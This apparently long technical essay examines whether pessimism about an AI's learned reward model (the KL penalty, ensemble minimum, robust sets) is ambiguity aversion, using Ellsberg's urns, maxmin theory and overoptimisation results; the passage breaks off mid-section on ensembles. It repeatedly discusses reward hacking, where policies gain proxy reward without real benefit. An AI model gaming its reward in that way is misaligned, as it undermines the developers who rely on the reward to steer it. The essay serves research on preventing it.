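# Ambiguity aversion toward an agent's own reward model

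## Learned rewards, and how risk differs from ambiguity

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. A person who has it will choose a bet with a known 50% chance of winning over a bet whose chance is unknown, even with no reason to think the second bet is worse. Daniel Ellsberg made the idea famous in 1961 with two thought experiments about coloured balls in urns, and economists have since developed many formal models of it. They distinguish it from risk aversion, which is a dislike of spread in the outcomes when the probabilities are known or settled.

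The distinction matters for artificial agents because many of them learn their goals from data. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. The learned reward, r̂, is the reward model's score for a response. The true reward, r*, is the response's actual value to the people whose preferences the reward model represents. Training that strongly optimizes r̂ tends to produce responses for which the two differ. Reward hacking usually means achieving a high r̂ without any gain in r*.

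Many training methods guard against this with some form of pessimism, meaning that they value an option below its average estimated reward because the estimate is uncertain. Some penalise the agent for drifting away from a trusted starting point. Others take the lowest score from several reward models, or plan for the worst reward function in a set. It is less clear why pessimism is sometimes the right response. The reason could be ambiguity aversion, ordinary risk aversion, or the need to correct an estimate that runs too high, which involves no aversion. These explanations are easy to confuse because they often favour the same response, but they imply different amounts of pessimism and different conditions under which it should go away.

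### From comparisons to a score

The raw material of a reward model is a pile of comparisons. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the standard recipe from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives each item i a hidden strength p_i above zero and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as an exponential, p_i = exp(r_i), turns this into

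P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

So two responses with equal scores each win 50% of the time, a response that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88% of the time.

To fit the scores, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole thing to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

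−log σ( r̂(x, y_c) − r̂(x, y_r) ).

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training averages this loss over the whole dataset, usually in a single pass, because repeated passes lead to overfitting.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, which makes it hard to compare the scores of two separately trained models. A bigger problem is that the fitted model gives a score to any text, including text unlike anything a person has compared, and the score doesn't show whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or none.

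### Training a policy on the score

The language model under training is a policy, π: for each prompt it assigns probabilities to responses. Training starts from a reference policy, π0, typically a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitation. The usual objective is

maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π0).

The expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π0), is the average of log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) over those responses. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows when π puts weight on text that π0 would rarely produce. A larger coefficient β penalizes this divergence more strongly.

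This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives for a general reward. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference:

π_β(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solve this for r̂ and substitute it into the objective. For each prompt, everything collapses to β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the best possible choice is π = π_β. An extra point of learned reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β). That is a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

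This penalty restrains the policy, but it is not obviously a form of pessimism. Its size depends on how probable a response was under π0, and nothing in the formula measures how well the data support the score. An unusual response with an excellent score therefore receives the same penalty whether the score is right or wrong. The same penalty can also be rewritten as planning against a worst-case reward function, which is the starting point for interpreting it in terms of ambiguity.

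### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring the gap between r̂ and r* requires access to r*, and asking people to judge responses at every step of training costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Because the gold model could score every response, they could track the proxy and gold scores together during optimisation.

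The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off, and fell. This is over-optimisation, the measurable form of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues summarised the gold curve with two short formulas. Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π0), and let a and b be fitted constants, with different values for each method and no connection to the penalty's β. Then the gain in gold score is

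- d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero, the reference policy's score, at twice that distance. The team chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, having started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

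Why does the gold score fall, when it could simply flatten out? Suppose first that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response rises with its proxy score at a rate of

Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real, so more proxy reward always means more true reward on average. Noise of this kind cannot turn the curve downwards. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to optimisation, which moves the policy's responses away from those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Any explanation of pessimism as a correction for noisy estimates must also account for this second failure.

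In their runs that varied β, the weight of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from π0. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier along the same curve, much as stopping the training earlier would have done. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score with no measurable gain in gold score, which widened the gap between the two, and the team set the penalty to zero in all its other experiments. They warned that this finding, which comes from a single set-up, might be especially sensitive to the training settings. Lambert writes, to the contrary, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, but cites no experiment for the claim.

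The gold model is itself a stand-in. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but not any gap between the labels people give and what they really want. It was also done in 2022, with models that are small by present standards.

A recent follow-up with a much larger gold model keeps the general picture and adds the role of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should be allowed to drift given the number of comparisons behind its reward model. In their theoretical model the true rewards of responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, each response suits a given prompt with probability p, and the agent has M comparisons and a divergence budget K. They proved that the gain over the reference policy cannot exceed

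σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The second term comes from counting the responses that the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The best an agent can do is find the top response among roughly 2pM candidates, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The divergence budget should therefore grow with log(pM). Exceeding that budget risks over-optimisation, while staying below it forgoes some achievable reward.

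Aouad and colleagues then tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is hard to determine there. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Five hundred times as much data raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool and did not train a policy, so they don't show how closely reinforcement learning follows the same law. If it does, a fixed amount of caution is wrong in principle, because the right amount depends on how much evidence the reward model was trained on.

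At the end of 2026, much of this still describes practice for open-ended tasks, but much less of it applies to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after pre-training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible and accepts learned reward models for qualities such as open-ended helpfulness. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models and, where rules cannot settle the matter, has a language model judge the response against a written rubric. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another Chinese model, describes a mixture of rules, learned outcome reward models and model judges, in which the learned models are more open to hacking and the judges are noisier. A judge's score is still a proxy, and policies hacked rubric scores too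 in the experiments in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). Use of the KL penalty also varies by task. Lambert, in a November 2026 revision of the textbook, calls it the most popular form of regularisation and says most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) use it. For reasoning and tool-using agents, however, Lambert notes in the lecture that developers often leave it out, and that GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 do without it.

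### Ellsberg's urns

None of the above says what kind of uncertainty a reward model leaves behind, and for that the urns help. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe two problems that Ellsberg posed. In the two-urn problem, Urn I holds 100 balls, each red or black, in a proportion nobody has disclosed. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. There are four bets, and each pays $100 or nothing:

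| | Urn I (unknown mix) | Urn II (50 red, 50 black) |
|---|---|---|
| Win if the ball is red | b1 | b2 |
| Win if the ball is black | b3 | b4 |

Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but the choice of urn matters to them. They prefer b2 to b1 and b4 to b3.

To test whether a single probability can explain those choices, let p be the person's probability that a ball from Urn I is red, and let u be the utility of money, with u($100) greater than u($0).

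1. Preferring b2 to b1 means that ½u($100) + ½u($0) is greater than p·u($100) + (1 − p)·u($0). Collecting terms gives (½ − p)(u($100) − u($0)) > 0, so p is below one half.
2. Preferring b4 to b3 means that ½u($100) + ½u($0) is greater than (1 − p)·u($100) + p·u($0). Collecting terms gives (p − ½)(u($100) − u($0)) > 0, so p is above one half.
3. No number is both.

The result depends only on the sign of u($100) − u($0), not on the curvature of the utility function. Economists usually represent risk aversion by that curvature, so no amount of risk aversion can produce this pattern, which makes the urns a useful test case.

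The other problem uses one urn with 90 balls: 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. But when yellow is added as a winning colour to both bets, they typically prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Someone with a definite probability for each colour should keep the same ranking, because both bets have changed in the same way. The first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the reverse. In each case people chose the bet with the known chance of winning, which is one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow.

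Ellsberg described ambiguity as a quality of one's information that depends on its "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'". How much several reward models agree is a measure of unanimity in this sense.

Not everyone thinks ambiguity should change a decision. Writers often credit the economist Frank Knight with the distinction between risk and unmeasurable uncertainty, but Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Knight expected people to form a probability estimate anyway and to act on it as they would on any other. Someone who did this for Urn I would settle on one half, by symmetry, and would have no reason to prefer Urn II. Whether an artificial agent should do the same is a new version of this old dispute.

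### The maxmin rule

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied the best-known formal alternative in 1989. In place of one probability distribution, the agent has a set C of them, the ambiguity set. It values each option f by the lowest expected utility that any member of the set assigns to it, and chooses the option for which this lowest value is highest:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Set u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0, and suppose C allows the share of red balls in Urn I to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on red is then worth 0.4, because the worst case is a red share of 0.4. A bet on black is also worth 0.4, because its worst case is a red share of 0.6. Both bets on Urn II are worth 0.5. The rule reproduces the typical choices because the worst distribution differs between the two Urn I bets. A wider set lowers the value of these bets further, down to zero if any mix is possible.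 If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Under this rule, a random choice between two bets can be worth more than either bet alone. If an agent tosses a fair coin and bets on red from Urn I on heads and on black on tails, its chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever the true share p. The mixture is worth 0.5, although each bet alone is worth 0.4. A maxmin agent can therefore hedge against its own ignorance by randomising. This matters for language models because a policy is already a probability distribution over responses.

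### From urns to reward functions

Carrying this over to a learned reward takes a short dictionary.

| | Ellsberg's Urn I | An agent with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown state | The colour of the drawn ball | Which reward function is true |
| Act | A bet | A policy |
| Payoff | The prize | The true reward |
| Missing information | The mix of colours | A trusted probability for each reward function |

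Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the problem up in nearly these terms. They start with a distribution P over reward functions and write the value of a policy as the average reward over prompts, responses and draws from P. The average over P can be taken first, so the value depends on P only through the mean reward function, which gives each response its average score under P.

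An agent that has one probability distribution over reward functions and maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if the mean reward function were certain. Its choices will not show how uncertain it is about what people want. Uncertainty about the reward is therefore not enough to justify pessimism. A case for pessimism must also reject at least one of three assumptions: that the agent has a single distribution, that it is indifferent to spread, or that the average score is a sound estimate.

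Wang and colleagues replace the single distribution with an ambiguity set centred on the learned reward, which contains every distribution over reward functions within a chosen distance δ. For a given prompt, this means considering every list of average scores within δ of the learned ones. Standard robust optimisation then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set, which is the maxmin rule again. They find this too cautious and prefer a variant based on regret.

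The dictionary leaves out some differences. The number of red balls in Ellsberg's urn must be between 0 and 100, but reward functions have no such natural boundary, so somebody must choose δ. A person who bets on an urn sees the ball afterwards, whereas training on a reward model may never reveal r*. A policy also affects which responses are scored, and therefore how reliable the scores are, while a bet does not change the mix of balls.

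### Two responses and five reward models

A small example makes the competing explanations easier to compare. A developer has trained a reward ensemble, several reward models fitted separately to the same kind of data, and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Five models score two responses to one prompt:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
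| Response A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1.4 | −2 |

B has the higher mean reward, 1.4 against 1 for A, but A has the higher minimum, 1 against −2 for B. Randomising does not help. If the policy picks B with probability q, the expected reward under the fifth model is 1 − 3q, so any weight on B lowers the worst case.

Taking the minimum is the maxmin rule with the largest ambiguity set the five models allow, which contains every way of dividing belief among them. A much smaller set, reflecting only moderate distrust of the equal weights, gives the same result. If the agent mostly accepts equal weights but allows that a fraction ε of its belief might belong entirely to the worst model, response B is worth 1.4 − 3.4ε, which falls below 1 once ε passes about 12%.

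Reward models have no natural zero, so the lowest score in an ensemble means very little unless the models are put on a common one. Adding 3 to both of Model 4's scores and 5 to both of Model 5's changes none of the preferences those models predict between A and B, and B's mean is still higher by 0.4. But the lowest score for A is now 1 and the lowest for B is 3, so ranking by the minimum now favors B instead of A. The example therefore assumes that the developer has put all five models on a common zero, as Gao and colleagues did for theirs by setting the average reward of the initial policy to zero.

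The KL penalty works differently in the same case. Suppose the policy trains on the mean score and only these two responses are available. If π0 gives them equal probability, the trained policy's odds of B over A are e^(0.4/β), which is above one for every β, so no penalty, however strong, makes it favour A. If π0 already gives A 80%, the trained policy still favours A as long as β is above roughly 0.29. The disagreement between the models has no effect in either case, and the result would be the same if all five had scored B at 1.4.

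One reason for an agent to prefer A is ambiguity. Nobody drew these five models from a population with known frequencies, so weighting each at one fifth is a convention, and the resulting figure of 1.4 is arbitrary too. An agent with no trusted weighting has a reason to guard against the bad models, and A is worth 1 under all five. This assumes that the models do not share an error about A, which is possible even though they agree. If somebody could establish that each model really had a one-in-five chance of being right, this reason would disappear.

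Risk aversion would remain after that discovery. An agent can fully accept the equal weights and still reject B because it judges that a three-in-five chance of 3 does not make up for a one-in-five chance of −2. People decline favourable but volatile investments for the same reason. Formal models of risk aversion subtract a penalty for variance or use an average that gives low scores more weight.

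The last answer does not require aversion to risk or ambiguity. B is being considered because it scored well, and many of the top-scoring responses among the thousands a policy might produce will have scores that are too high. On this account, B's score of 1.4 is too high. If the true reward of responses like B averages 0.8, an agent indifferent to risk and ambiguity will still choose A, since 1 is more than 0.8. The strength of this answer depends on where the scores come from. When r̂ is the exact expected value of r* given the data, as it is for the proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct in their proof, a policy's expected learned reward equals its expected true reward however hard it optimises, so the scores need no correction.

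## The ambiguity view of the KL penalty

A policy that maximises learned reward minus the KL penalty, β KL(π‖π0), also maximises its expected reward under the worst member of a particular set of reward functions, which is the maxmin rule. Yet of the common forms of caution, the KL penalty looks least like ambiguity aversion, and in the example with five reward models it ignored their disagreement. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) recasts the penalty as a game against an imaginary adversary who lowers the agent's rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) then works out which reward functions that adversary can choose.

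### From a penalty to a worst case

Take a single prompt, and let Δr(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates response y, so that the true reward is r̂(y) − Δr(y). A negative Δr(y) means that the model underrates the response. Suppose the agent treats an error function Δr as possible whenever

Σ π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all responses. Then for every policy π,

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π0) = min over possible Δr of E_π[r̂ − Δr].

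The proof takes three steps.

1. Writing out the divergence gives E_π[Δr] − β KL(π‖π0) = β Σ π(y) log( π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) / π(y) ).
2. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The right-hand side is therefore at most β log Σ π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β), which is at most β log 1 = 0. So no possible error costs the policy more than β KL(π‖π0).
3. One error costs exactly that much: Δr(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)). Its average under π is β KL(π‖π0) by definition, and it satisfies the constraint because π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) is then just π(y), which sums to one.

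Brekelmans and colleagues reach the same result through convex duality, which rests on the fact that a convex function's tangents determine it completely. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, as is Ortega and Lee's.) Their route passes through an intermediate formula that is close to Ortega and Lee's game:

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π0) = min over all Δr of { E_π[r̂ − Δr] + β( Σ π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) − 1 ) }.

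Here the adversary may choose any error, but it incurs a penalty that grows exponentially as it lowers a response's reward. This penalty is zero at the adversary's best choice, so a fixed limit can replace it without changing the answer.

The constraint does not contain π, so the agent faces the same set of reward functions whichever policy it considers. This is what makes the form truly maxmin. If the set could change with the policy, any penalty would qualify, because one could give each policy a set containing only the learned reward minus that policy's penalty. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a similar identity for agents with an entropy bonus, but their set averages over the situations a policy visits and so depends on the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues describe another policy-dependent set, which Derman, Geist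 and Mannor attached to the KL penalty and whose limit on each action's reward contains π. Brekelmans and colleagues also write their own set with a policy subscript, but for the KL penalty that set does not depend on the policy.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's ambiguity sets contain probability distributions rather than reward functions, but a set of reward functions is easy to convert into a set of distributions. A policy's expected reward depends only on the mean reward function, so the matching ambiguity set contains every distribution over reward functions with mean r̂ − Δr for some possible Δr. With many prompts, the constraint applies to each prompt separately.

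### The reference policy as the known urn

If Δr is zero everywhere, the sum in the constraint is one, so the learned reward belongs to the set and lies on its boundary. The reward model can overrate some responses only if it underrates others. Since exp(z) is always at least 1 + z, the constraint implies that the average of Δr under π0 is at most zero. Therefore, no reward function in the set gives the reference policy a lower expected reward than the learned reward does.

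The reference policy therefore corresponds to Ellsberg's Urn II, whose mix is known. Its worst-case value equals its face value, while every other policy's worst case is lower than its face value by β KL(π‖π0). On this view, the divergence measures how much ambiguity a policy takes on, and β is the amount by which each unit of it lowers the worst-case value. The assumption about π0 is stronger than it may look, but it is partly justified because developers know the reference policy well and often train the reward model on responses like its own, so an average score over those responses should be fairly reliable. The set also excludes an error that lowers every score by the same amount, but this doesn't matter because only differences between scores affect the choice of policy.

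How wrong can the score of one response be? No term in the constraint is negative, so no single term can exceed one. That means π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) ≤ 1, or

Δr(y) ≤ β log(1/π0(y)).

The agent allows for the reward model overrating a response that π0 produces one time in a thousand by at most 6.9β, and a one-in-a-million response by at most 13.8β. It sets no limit on how much the model may underrate a response, but that possibility never helps the agent in the worst case.

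For language models, the bound is loose for an error on a single response but tight for an error that many responses share. A particular answer several hundred words long might have a probability of e^(−200) under π0, and with β at 0.1 the set then allows an error of up to 20 points on it. If the reward model instead overrates a whole group of responses equally, and the group has total probability q under π0, the set allows an error of at most β log(1/q). If a tenth of the reference policy's answers are long and the reward model has a uniform bias towards them, the set covers a bias of up to 0.23 points with β at 0.1, enough to raise a long answer's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 56%. A larger length bias falls outside the set.

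Increasing β adds reward functions to the set and removes none. As β goes to infinity, the constraint requires only that the average error under π0 is not positive.

### Two responses, worked through

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the result with two actions whose learned rewards are 1.1 and 0.8. An agent without a penalty would always pick the first. If the actions are two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, the penalised policy picks the first with odds of e^(0.3/β) to 1. The table also gives the worst-case reward function for that policy.

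| β | Policy | Worst-case change to response 1 | Worst-case change to response 2 | Worst-case reward of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.953, 0.047) | −0.064 | +0.236 | 1.036 |
| 1 | (0.574, 0.426) | −0.139 | +0.161 | 0.961 |
| 10 | (0.507, 0.493) | −0.149 | +0.151 | 0.951 |

We can check the middle row using Δr = β log(π/π0). For the first response, Δr is log(0.574/0.5) = 0.139, and 1.1 − 0.139 = 0.961. For the second, Δr is log(0.426/0.5) = −0.161, and 0.8 + 0.161 = 0.961.

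The two worst-case rewards are always equal under the best penalised policy, which is π0(y) exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z. Substituting this policy into the formula for the worst error gives Δr(y) = r̂(y) − β log Z, so r̂(y) − Δr(y) = β log Z for every response. Ortega and Lee call this indifference and connect it to Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy leaves the other with nothing to gain by favouring one option over another. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst-case rewards differ between actions when the policy is suboptimal.

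Indifference also proves that the policy is optimal for a maxmin agent. With β still at 1, one reward function in the set gives both responses a reward of 0.961. Every policy earns 0.961 under that function, so no policy can guarantee more, and the mixed policy does guarantee that much. Always giving the first response guarantees only 1.1 − log 2, or about 0.407, and copying the reference guarantees 0.95.

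With β at 0.1, hedging hardly matters. Always choosing the first response guarantees a reward of 1.031, against 1.036 for the best mixture, because the first response's reward can fall by at most 0.069, however much the second's rises. On a plot of the possible pairs of rewards, with one response on each axis, the edge of the set is close to a right angle for small β and close to a straight line for large β. The worst case is where the edge crosses the diagonal, and its slope at that point gives the policy's odds.

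Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world, where an agent earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping into water. In a square next to the goal, the worst-case reward function lowered the payoff for stepping towards the goal and raised it for stepping towards the water. The agent spread its moves widely under a strong penalty but behaved almost deterministically under a weak one, where the set of reward functions allowed only small reductions in reward.

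### Why one might call this ambiguity aversion

If the true reward belongs to the set, the identity guarantees that a policy's expected true reward is at least E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π0), which is the quantity that training maximises. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent could use a penalty this way to express uncertainty about its own reward estimate, and they mention learning from human preferences as a natural application.

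The argument uses no probabilities over reward functions, which is the main reason to speak of ambiguity rather than risk. The developer has to specify which combinations of errors to guard against, but not how likely the reward model is to overrate a given response by half a point. The reference policy is a probability distribution over responses, not over hypotheses about what people want. An agent with a single distribution over reward functions and no dislike of spread would always pick the response with the highest mean score.

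The penalised agent randomises instead, as a maxmin agent can do with bets on Urn I. In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, the economists Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) study people who choose as if they maximised expected utility plus a nonlinear function of their own choice probabilities. The KL-penalised objective has this form. The paper shows that such preferences correspond to a kind of ambiguity aversion in someone who is uncertain about their own true utility. An agent with a learned reward is in a similar position.

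Randomising can be a practical hedge as well as a mathematical one. Eysenbach and Levine trained robot policies to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got round the obstacle, while the policy trained without one used a single route and almost always hit it. The experiment changed the environment, not the reward, and they stress that this kind of robustness needs a fairly large entropy coefficient.

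The hedge protects E_π[r*], the expected true reward. This expectation matters in deployment because a model answers similar prompts many times, and its average true reward over those answers approaches E_π[r*]. Within a single conversation, though, a bad response is no better for having been sampled at random.

### Does the value look risk-seeking?

The highest value that the penalised objective can reach is

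β log Z = β log E_π0[exp(r̂/β)].

This looks like the opposite of caution as a valuation of responses drawn at random from π0. The exponential gives extra weight to high scores, so the value is above the average score whenever the scores differ. In the two-response case with β at 1, the value is 0.961 and the average is 0.95. When the differences are small, the value is roughly the mean plus the variance divided by 2β, so it rises with the spread. Ortega and Lee note that the same formula runs from the minimum, through the mean, to the maximum as its parameter goes from large negative values to large positive ones. An ordinary KL penalty uses the half between the mean and the maximum. The cautious half, between the minimum and the mean, is the entropic value, −θ log E[exp(−r/θ)], which is 0.939 for an even lottery between 1.1 and 0.8 when θ is 1. Economists' multiplier preferences also belong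 to the cautious half, because their KL term restrains nature's choice of probabilities rather than the agent's choice of policy.

This objection seems to me less serious than it looks, because the agent does not have to accept a random draw from π0.

The agent benefits from differences between options because it can choose among them. The valuation of the policy it adopts is still cautious. With β at 1, that policy has an expected learned reward of 0.972 but a value of 0.961 under the objective.

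The objection does point to an important distinction between how much scores vary across responses and how uncertain the true reward of any single response is. The value β log Z depends on the variation across responses but does not measure the uncertainty about each one's reward.

### Every convex penalty has a worst case

A more damaging objection is that the result is too general. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that any convex penalty on a policy's behaviour turns the problem into one with an adversarial reward, and that the resulting policy is optimal for the worst-case reward function.

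For a single prompt, subtracting any well-behaved convex penalty, not just KL, from expected reward gives a worst case over a fixed set of reward functions. At each policy π, the penalty equals the highest value its tangents take there. Each tangent is a linear function of the probabilities plus a constant. Since the probabilities sum to one, the constant can go into the linear part, which makes the tangent the expected value under π of some function Δr of the response. If Δr is read as an error in the reward, the penalty is the largest expected error in a fixed family, and subtracting it gives the worst case. Conversely, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that planning for the worst reward in a given set, such as a norm-bounded set, amounts to penalising the policy.

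Many agents therefore count as ambiguity-averse under this view. They include agents with an entropy bonus, which, as Husain and colleagues point out, developers mostly add for exploration. Someone who wants a robot to try many actions early in training need not doubt the reward function. Even the investor in modern portfolio theory counts, although subtracting a penalty for the variance of returns is a textbook case of risk aversion, because Ortega and Lee use the same method to construct an adversary for that penalty.

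Other penalties also produce quite different sets from the same scores. Brekelmans and colleagues replace the KL divergence with half the chi-squared divergence in the two-response example. With a coefficient of 0.1, the best policy always gives the first response, and the worst-case rewards are 1.05 and 0.95. The agent still has a worst case, even though it doesn't hedge and isn't indifferent between the responses.

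Replacing a KL penalty to the uniform policy with an entropy bonus leaves the policy unchanged but shifts every reward function in the set. With n possible responses, entropy differs from the negative KL divergence only by the constant log n. For the two responses with β at 1, the entropy version gives each a worst-case reward of 1.654, which is higher than either learned reward. Eysenbach and Levine use the entropy version and conclude that such agents are not robust with respect to the reward they train on, and that a stronger bonus can make the set smaller. Brekelmans and colleagues trace both conclusions to the missing reference policy. With the KL version, the set includes the learned reward, and a stronger penalty enlarges the set.

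The ambiguity view describes the agent's preferences correctly. Under a convex penalty, a blend of two equally good policies is at least as good as either one. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory uses essentially this preference for hedging to define aversion to uncertainty. This shared property explains why every convex penalty has a maxmin form. But people can want mixtures for other reasons. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) explains random choice through people's preferences over lotteries, with no need for unknown probabilities. The maxmin form establishes that a KL-penalised agent chooses as a maxmin agent would. Whether distrust of the reward is a good reason to choose that way depends on whether the set of rewards in that form contains the errors worth worrying about.

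### The set ignores the evidence

The ambiguity view is weakest on the amount of data behind the reward model. The set depends only on the learned reward at its centre, the reference policy and β. If a developer collects a hundred times as much preference data, r̂ will improve, but the set of possible errors around it will be as large as before.

A sensible person drawing balls from Ellsberg's Urn I, with replacement, would narrow the range of plausible mixes, and after a few thousand draws would see little difference between Urn I and Urn II. The KL set does not narrow as evidence accumulates, and it can change without any new evidence. Suppose the developer replaces the even reference policy with one that gives the first response two times in three. With β at 1, the largest overestimate the set allows for that response's reward falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

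One reply is that π0 is a proxy for evidence. If people compared responses that came from the reference policy, common types of response appear often in the data and rare types seldom do. The bound β log(1/π0(y)) correctly allows larger errors for rarer responses, but the size of the allowed error doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. In ordinary statistics, the error in the estimated reward of a type of response with share q falls roughly as 1/√(Mq), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 would cut that error by a factor of ten but leave the KL bound unchanged. The proxy fails altogether if the developer later gathers comparisons on responses from the trained policy and leaves π0 as it was. The penalty then applies in full when the agent moves toward responses that people have examined closely.

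A developer can lower β as the data accumulate, which would fit the finding of Aouad and colleagues that the best divergence budget grows with the number of comparisons. This makes the ambiguity view more defensible, but the evidence then enters through the developer's choice of β and not through the penalty itself. Also, if the comparisons clearly show what people want from summaries but provide almost no evidence about medical advice, a single β cannot shrink the set for summaries while leaving it wide for medical advice.

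The other reply is that the set need not come from evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive an agent's set from its preferences, and their axioms do not require it to match any body of data. On that reading, β expresses an attitude, like a person's degree of risk aversion, and cannot be mistaken. This is consistent, but it gives up most of what made the ambiguity view attractive as a justification. A developer adds caution because the reward model may be wrong in particular ways, and wants less caution where the model has proved reliable. That requires a set that comes from the preference data or from disagreement between reward models.

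## The ambiguity view of reward ensembles and robust decision processes

A reward ensemble comes with an ambiguity set already in it, namely its member models. The most common cautious way to use one is to give each response the lowest score that any member gives it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, call this worst-case optimisation and define it as

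r_low(x, y) = min over i of r_i(x, y),

where r_i is the i-th reward model. They trained five models on identical data with identical settings and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order in which the model sees the data. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, and different seeds are the simplest recipe, sometimes with a resampled dataset for each member.

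This is a maxmin rule when the choice is between single responses, as in the example with five reward models. But a policy is a distribution over responses, so it matters whether the minimum comes before or after the averaging.

### Per response or per policy

Suppose two reward models score three responses to one prompt. C might be brief, D thorough, and E a mediocre compromise. The models disagree about whether people want brief or thorough answers.

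| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The per-response minimum takes the lowest score for each response and then averages, so a policy is worth E_π[min_i r_i(y)]. The best policy always gives response E and is worth 0.4.

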